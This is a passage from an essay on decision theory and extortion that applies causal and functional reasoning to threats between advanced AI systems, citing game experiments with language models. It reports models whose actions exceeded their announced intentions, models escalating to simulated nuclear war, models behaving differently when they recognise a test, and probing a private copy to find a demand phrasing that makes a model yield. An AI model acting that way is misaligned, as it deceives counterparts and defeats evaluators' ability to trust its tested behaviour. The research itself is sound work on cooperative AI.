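Schwarz thinks a causal reasoner can get most of the protection of a policy of refusing from its preferences. A blackmailer who can tell that someone is too proud to pay will leave them alone, just as she would a functional decision theorist. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner that cares about what happens to others.

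Suppose a target with the standard payoffs gets an extra v from defying a threat. Refusing gives it v - 1 and yielding gives it 0, so it refuses whenever v is above 1. It is then a resolute type, and it refuses even when the threat is secret, one-shot or the last in a series, without departing from causal decision theory. But the preference deters only threateners who can detect it.

Schwarz suggests that such preferences may explain why evolution didn't have to produce agents who reason in the functional way. Situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma were probably common in our evolutionary history, and pride or concern for others could have led people to act well in them. For a fuller account, he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

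A taste for defiance can make a target refuse when a policy based on prediction would have it pay. In the example where paying loses 1 and refusing loses 9, the target would have to value defiance at more than 8 to refuse. It would then refuse even if q were only 0.8, when a functional decision theorist would pay. Not counting the satisfaction of defiance, it would lose 1.8 on average by refusing, instead of 0.8 by paying. It would also refuse a threatener that gains from making threats even when targets refuse, although this deters nobody. To refuse Schwarz's $1 demand, it would have to value defiance almost as much as avoiding ruin.

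*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that changing what the agent wants replaces the problem instead of solving it. It points out that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection is fair if the question is what a target with the original preferences should do. But Schwarz also asks how to build an agent that does well, and the designer of such an agent can choose its preferences. Real people often care about integrity and punishing unfair demands, so a model in which they care only about money may not describe them accurately.

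### A target that may be a simulation

A causal reasoner might also refuse because it isn't sure that it is the real target. Suppose the threatener predicts the target's response by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated target has the same experiences as the real one. The threatener then threatens the real target only if the simulated one yields to the threat. A refusal by the simulated target therefore prevents the threat to the real one.

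Let s now be the target's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares only about what happens to the real target. If it is the simulation, refusing gives the real target a instead of the 0 it would get by yielding to the threat. If it is the real target, refusing gives it -1 instead of 0. It should therefore refuse when

s × a > (1 - s) × 1,

which means that s must be above 1/(1 + a). With a = 2, the threshold is 1/3.

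The threshold applies if the real target would yield on receiving the threat. If the real target would refuse, a simulated refusal also saves it from the punishment, so the gain from simulated refusal rises from a to a + 1 and the threshold falls to 1/(2 + a), or 1/4 when a is 2. If s lies between 1/4 and 1/3, a target should do whatever it expects its real counterpart to do.

Suppose the threatener runs one simulation for each real target. A target that always yields appears once in the simulation and once in reality. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated target or the real one, s is 1/2, which is above 1/(1 + a) whenever a is above 1. Refusing is therefore better under the standard payoffs. In the example where paying loses 1 and refusing loses 9, a is 1/8, so s would have to be above 8/9 and 1/2 is not enough.

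This argument uses only causal reasoning, but it doesn't cover every kind of prediction. A blackmailer who judges that someone will probably pay because they look nervous has not created a simulated person with experiences. Also, a simulated target that cared only about its own fate would have no reason to help the real one.

Some defenders of functional decision theory make the broader claim that the person facing the blackmail could be merely hypothetical, and that the decision whether to pay settles whether they are real. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a reply to him that makes this argument. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Causal decision theory supports him because a person who doesn't exist cannot cause anything, although a running simulation can affect what the threatener does.

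### Where the theories still disagree

Reputation gives a causal reasoner enough reason to refuse when later threateners will learn of its reply and respond to it, and deterring them is worth more than the present loss. A taste for defiance or a real chance that it is a simulation can also give it enough reason to refuse some threats that are secret, final or one-shot. Causal reasoning and refusing as a matter of policy still lead to different replies when a target with ordinary preferences knows it is real and faces such a threat from someone who predicted its reply.

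How accurate the threatener must be before functional decision theory favours refusing depends on the size of the demand. If no threat leaves the target with a, yielding loses it a and refusing loses it a + 1. Repeating the earlier calculation with these losses shows that refusing is the better policy when q is above

(a + 1)/(2a + 1).

With a = 2, this is only 0.6. If someone demands $90 and threatens $100 of damage, it is about 0.53. If they demand $1 and threaten $100,000 of damage, it is about 0.99999.

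Schwarz's example is therefore the kind that most favours his side, because refusing would be ruinous and the policy would be justified only if the threatener could predict refusals almost perfectly. Large demands suit functional decision theory better, because refusing can be the better policy even if the threatener is only slightly better than chance at telling who would refuse, and a target that refuses by mistake loses little more than it would have paid. A causal reasoner would still pay the $90 if nobody else would find out.

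## Judging conflicts between advanced AI systems

A causal reasoner that would pay $90 in secret might refuse in public, so how well reputation protects an advanced AI system depends on whether it will face more threats, whether it can withstand the harm from refusing, and whether later threateners will find out what it did. These conditions are harder to judge for software than for a chain store, because the software's owners can copy it, replace it, erase its memory or let outsiders read its code.

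### What research agendas say about repetition

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent destructive conflict between AI systems. Clifton warns that the losses from failed bargaining may increase massively as the parties become more capable. Clifton also expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. Each change affects reputation. A system that can visibly bind itself needs a track record less, one that can modify itself may stop behaving as its record suggests, and a rival that can model it may ignore its record.

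The Effective Altruism Foundation published a version of the same agenda that discusses credibility in more detail. A threatener that cannot bind itself may still become credible by repeatedly doing what it said it would, so repetition can help the threatener as well as the target. AI systems lack some signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger, though they might acquire humanlike habits through training. People often reject an unfair division of money even when doing so leaves both sides with nothing, and a system with that habit would be more likely to refuse a threat or carry one out.

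*Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise argues that a threatener's reputation can help or hurt it. Carrying out a threat can make others fear the threatener, but it can also make them less willing to cooperate or trade with it. The essay tentatively predicts that the overall effect will be bad for most threateners.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call repetition perhaps the best-known way to achieve cooperation, but point out that some games are not repeated, for example because "a nuclear war is fought only once." They leave open how many conflicts between AI systems will also happen only once.

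They also discuss Moon and Conitzer's model of players on a social network. If one player cheats another, third parties may hear about it and stop cooperating with the cheater. As Moon and Conitzer gradually changed the conditions in their experiments, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the players to none. If deterrence among AI systems works similarly, it could end abruptly when news starts to flow slightly less well.

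### When there is nobody left to deter

Even if only a few AI systems are powerful enough to make serious threats, they could meet often enough for reputation to matter. Three systems that compete for chips, energy and customers could have a dispute every day. The greater difficulty is that the same rivals keep returning, so each has its own reputation to protect. Refusing a threat may then start a war of attrition, whereas refusing one stranger in a series could quickly deter later ones.

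A decisive conflict is a more serious problem because, if the winner gains permanent control, the loser has no later encounters in which a reputation for refusing threats could help. A system might still refuse if yielding would save it little, as when a threatener demands half of the system's computing power and would use it to seize the rest. Reputation fails most clearly as a defence when the demand is modest but the threatened harm is ruinous and permanent.

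Greater capabilities don't by themselves make refusing a threat worse than yielding to it. If every threat becomes a hundred times as harmful, the later losses that deterrence prevents also become a hundred times as large, so they still compare the same way with the harm from refusing now. The target has much more reason to yield if one threat is far larger than the rest, or if refusing would probably destroy the target.

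AI systems might also make threats faster than news of them can spread. In a later agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may make the commitment, leaving them with incompatible demands.

The same delay can prevent a reputation from deterring threats. Suppose 1,000 threateners commit to their threats within one second, and news of the target's first reply takes a minute to reach them. Refusing the first threat would deter none of the others. When a target weighs the deterrent value of refusing, it should therefore count only the threateners that will still be undecided when the news reaches them.

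Clifton describes a related danger called a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. The standard comparison is two drivers heading towards each other, each trying to be the first to throw away the steering wheel. A threatener in such a race has reason to commit before it learns about the target's record. Clifton notes that transparency could make the race better or worse. Close monitoring might reveal a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but each side also has more reason to commit if the other can see it do so.

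Finally, two systems could make and settle a threat over a private channel in less than a second. Unless the punishment is visible or one side publishes the exchange, nobody else would learn anything from a refusal.

### One refusal for many copies

In some respects, software could build a reputation more easily than a person or company. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies, or near-copies, of the same agent to act for them. A threatener that learns how one copy replied has also learned something about the others.

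Suppose 1,000 customers each use a copy of the same negotiating agent, and each copy expects to face only one threat. If threateners judged each copy separately, every encounter would be one-shot and an ordinary copy would yield. If they treated the copies as one target, the copies together would face a series of up to 1,000 encounters. With b = 1/2 and a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that the agent is resolute, at most nine of the customers would be threatened if every copy refused.

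The nine copies that refused would bear the losses, though, while other copies got the benefit. A causal reasoner accepts such a loss only if it cares about the other copies or their customers. Let w be the weight it gives to another copy's payoff relative to its own. If refusing would deter threats against 100 other copies, it is worthwhile when

100 × w × a > 1.

With a = 2, w only has to exceed 0.5%, so a little concern for the others is enough. But an agent that serves only its own customer may have none, and that customer might even compete with the customers the agent would protect.

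A causal reasoner has no further reason to refuse just because the copies think alike. Its choice is evidence of what they will do, but does not cause them to do it. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by the outcomes one should expect given that the agent chooses it, that evidence can count in favour of refusing. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one standard learning method leads to more causal behaviour, and other work in which different methods lead to evidential behaviour. A system's response may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

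The agent's supplier could solve the problem by instructing every copy to refuse, much as a government could for a group of companies. The supplier could also compensate the nine customers who suffer. If each refusal leaves a customer 1 unit worse off and the losses are shared equally, each of the 1,000 customers would lose only 0.009 units.

If a copy refuses a threat and is destroyed, its refusal can still protect the remaining copies, as long as threateners know about it. Having copies also makes a lapse more harmful, because if one copy yields, threateners may conclude that all 1,000 would.

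*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers whether a target could protect itself by splitting into several agents. If those agents reliably retaliate together, a threatener has less to gain from threatening any one of them but just as much to lose. If they don't, the threatener can extort them one at a time. The essay doesn't firmly conclude that splitting would help. A reputation shared by copies of an agent has the same weakness if the copies don't act for one another.

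### When a new version inherits an old record

A system's record is useful only while the system keeps behaving the same way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested how consistently systems behave from one version to the next. Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 kinds of game, in 51,906 trials. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

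| Developer | Earlier model | Cooperation rate | Later model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Some models changed much less. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Even so, the study's figures show that two models from the same developer can behave very differently. We can't infer from them how often a new version would reverse its response to extortion, because cooperating in these games is different from refusing a threat.

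Suppose a threatener is 60% sure that an old version is resolute. It thinks there is a 70% chance that an update has kept this disposition, and it would otherwise give the new version only a 10% chance of being resolute. Its belief falls to

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

With b = 1/2, the old version was safe even from a lone threat. The update removed that protection, and the new version may have to refuse further threats to regain it.

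Identifiers for AI agents would help threateners connect past replies to the right system, but only if they contained the right information. If an identifier names only the developer, a weak new version can benefit from an old version's record until threateners notice and stop trusting the record. If the identifier changes with every update, each version has to build a new reputation. It would be better to identify the exact version and publish tests of how closely it matches the previous one. Logs could record how each version replied to real demands, but they would also need to record which demands came with a committed threat.

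Erasing an agent's memory can affect reputation too. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that designers may want an agent to forget its past for privacy reasons. Forgetting may also help a target resist pressure. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a carpet seller who asks $10,000 and tries to seem too stubborn to accept less. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 but believes the seller values the carpet at only $2,000. If the buyer can forget how many rounds of haggling have passed, the seller's persistence has less effect. An AI target could similarly weaken a returning threatener's reputation by forgetting how often the threatener had made threats before.

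### Small disputes as a guide to large ones

Frequent small disputes might give an AI system a useful record before it faces a large dispute. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides evidence on whether such a record would be reliable. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

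On every turn, each model announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choices. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. The models could remember their rival's conduct, although their memory of older events mostly faded.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Payne reports that its opponents didn't adapt, although their record of its past moves showed the pattern. Someone who had seen only how Claude acted in small disputes would have trusted its announcements too much in large ones.

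GPT-5.2's behavior changed even more when there was a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini then cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and predicted a conventional attack. On the 19th turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out nuclear war.

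This is the opposite of what Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model predicts for an ordinary target, which becomes more willing to yield as the end approaches. A threatener that saved its largest threat for the last turn, expecting the target to yield, could therefore make a disastrous mistake. But the comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.2 was also trying to win the game, whereas the target in the model can only react to threats.

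Some of Affonso's models behaved more like Kreps and Wilson's ordinary type. In ten-round games of cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time through the ninth, and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction. A target that refused even the last threat would be similarly hard to interpret, because it might be resolute or might not have noticed that no later threats remained.

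In Payne's games, threats rarely made opponents back down. Payne could observe the next turn after 268 nuclear-level actions. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these, and after 18% of those that involved tactical nuclear strikes or something more severe. The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

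A reputation for never conceding protects a target from extortion only if threateners respond to it. When neither side will give way, both suffer. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh, although each copy considered the other highly credible. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. One such game per model is weak evidence about how copies behave, but it shows that running the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee peace.

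### What these experiments leave open

Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. The instructions also gave the fictional leaders different temperaments. Some scenarios described other countries as watching, but each game had only two players, so no third player could respond to what it had seen.

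*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) examines repeated pressure in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, where an agent faces a more varied and changing population of people and other agents. One part tests how buyers' purchases change when a seller deceives them more heavily or more often. The study measures cooperation rather than trust and doesn't estimate the point at which others stop cooperating, so we can't use it to estimate how many refused threats would make a threatener give up.

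*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests how well language models predict people's choices in bargaining and other games, using 10,050 human decisions for each model. In one game, buyers can learn from a seller's record over 20 rounds. The results are relevant to how well a threatener might predict a human target, but they don't show how a model would respond to a threat.

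The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that simple experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real situations. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour, and classic games probably appear in its training data. Current models aren't very strategic, so apparent cooperation may just be a failure to pursue a goal. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

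The Foundation proposes testing particular properties of agents across many different tasks. Relevant properties include whether an agent assumes that reputation will matter, how much it values the future and how easily others can exploit it. The Foundation cites, as an example, a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) that tests how language models reason about decision theory in Newcomb-like problems. The dataset's questions can help show whether a model understands what causal decision theory recommends. But a model could answer them correctly and still act differently when a real threat put its owner's money or its own survival at stake.

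### Inspecting a system instead of its record

A threatener that has a system's code or its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) may not need a public record. It can run a private copy, threaten it repeatedly and see how the copy responds.

Inspection helps a target that really would refuse, because the target could prove its resolve in tests that hurt nobody instead of suffering nine executed threats. If the target is an ordinary causal reasoner, inspection helps the threatener, because the tests may reveal that the target would yield to a last or secret threat. Threateners' doubts protect an ordinary target with a good public reputation, and inspection can remove those doubts.

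Dilmé and Kolb calculate how much outside information such a reputation can withstand. Suppose an inspector publishes a noisy score after each encounter. Scores for resolute and ordinary targets follow bell curves of the same width, but resolute targets score higher on average. Let g be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Under the standard payoffs, their result implies that a sufficiently patient ordinary target can still deter early threats in a very long series if

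g²/2 ≤ (a/(a + 1)) × ln(1/b).

With a = 2 and b = 1/2, this is true for gaps up to about 0.96. If the target loses 10 instead of 1 by refusing a threat, the guarantee covers gaps only up to about 0.48, so larger losses from refusing leave less room for inspection.

If the scores are informative enough, extending the series stops helping. With the standard payoffs, if the gap is above about 2.3, threateners who start with a low enough belief in the target's resolve will go ahead however long the series is. More patience doesn't help either. The scores soon expose an ordinary target, so refusing can protect it for only a limited time.

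Private testing is more dangerous for the target if its behaviour is inconsistent. Suppose a model yields to 2% of the ways a threatener might phrase a demand. A threatener that tries 100 independently chosen versions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use on the deployed system. The target could yield to the first real threat it receives, even though its public record may contain only refusals.

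The threatener must allow for a model behaving differently in tests. A model that recognises a test might refuse there and yield in reality. If it can't tell the difference and cares about the real target, the simulation argument from the previous section gives even a causal reasoner a reason to refuse. The threatener must also check that the code it inspected controls what the target does. The Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates the problem with two robots that read each other's programs and then press a button. A robot's hand might not do what its program specifies.

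Access to code can sometimes make reputation unnecessary. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. But this is fragile, because programs with the same aim may have different code. A more flexible program cooperates 1% of the time without checking, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move.

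It is much less clear who benefits when both sides of a threat can read each other's code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the threatener might make no threat because it foresees a refusal, or the target might yield because it foresees that the threatener will follow through. The essay finds no obvious solution, even if both sides can simulate each other perfectly.

If a threatener can read the target's code but the target can't read the threatener's, the target may have the advantage. It can bind itself to refuse and be sure that the threatener will know, while it wouldn't see any commitment the threatener made. Opening its code to threateners can therefore help a causal reasoner, provided it binds itself before any threat arrives. If it hasn't, the threatener will see that it will yield. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of subagents with instructions that outsiders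 can check suggests one way for the target to bind itself. It could hand control of its money to a subagent that is unable to pay extortion.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent manages contracts for a shipping company. A rival system demands one of the contracts and makes a threat of size 6, to corrupt the agent's data. Under the earlier formula, with a = 2 and d = 0.9, the agent can refuse threats up to size 18 if everyone learns of the refusal.

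The agent has an 80% chance of surviving the attack, and there is a 50% chance that later threateners will hear how it replied. If these chances are independent, the limit falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 18, or 7.2, and the agent should still refuse.

Now suppose that before each later encounter there is a 10% chance that the developer releases a new version and threateners ignore the old record. A refusal then protects the agent only until the next release, so the discount factor for the gains from refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The future gains from a refusal that everyone learns about fall from 18 to about 8.5, and the limit falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 8.5, or 3.4, so the agent should now yield.

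The agent might change its mind if it cared about other copies of itself. Suppose the company has 19 of them, each facing a similar series of threats, and the agent gives each one 10% of the weight it gives itself. Its refusal could protect them even if the agent didn't survive, so they add 19 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 8.5, or about 8.1, to the limit.

| Circumstances, each added to those above | Largest threat worth refusing | Reply to a threat of size 6 |
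|---|---|---|
| Agent sure to survive, refusal sure to become known | 18 | Refuse |
| 80% chance of survival | 14.4 | Refuse |
| 50% chance that the refusal becomes known | 7.2 | Refuse |
| 10% chance before each encounter of a new version without the record | 3.4 | Yield |
| 19 other copies, each with 10% weight | 11.5 | Refuse |

These figures extend the standard payoffs and are not published results. They also assume that a refusal deters every later threatener that hears of it, which neither Payne's games nor Affonso's gives much reason to expect. If only half of those threateners were deterred, the final limit would fall to about 5.8 and the agent should yield after all.
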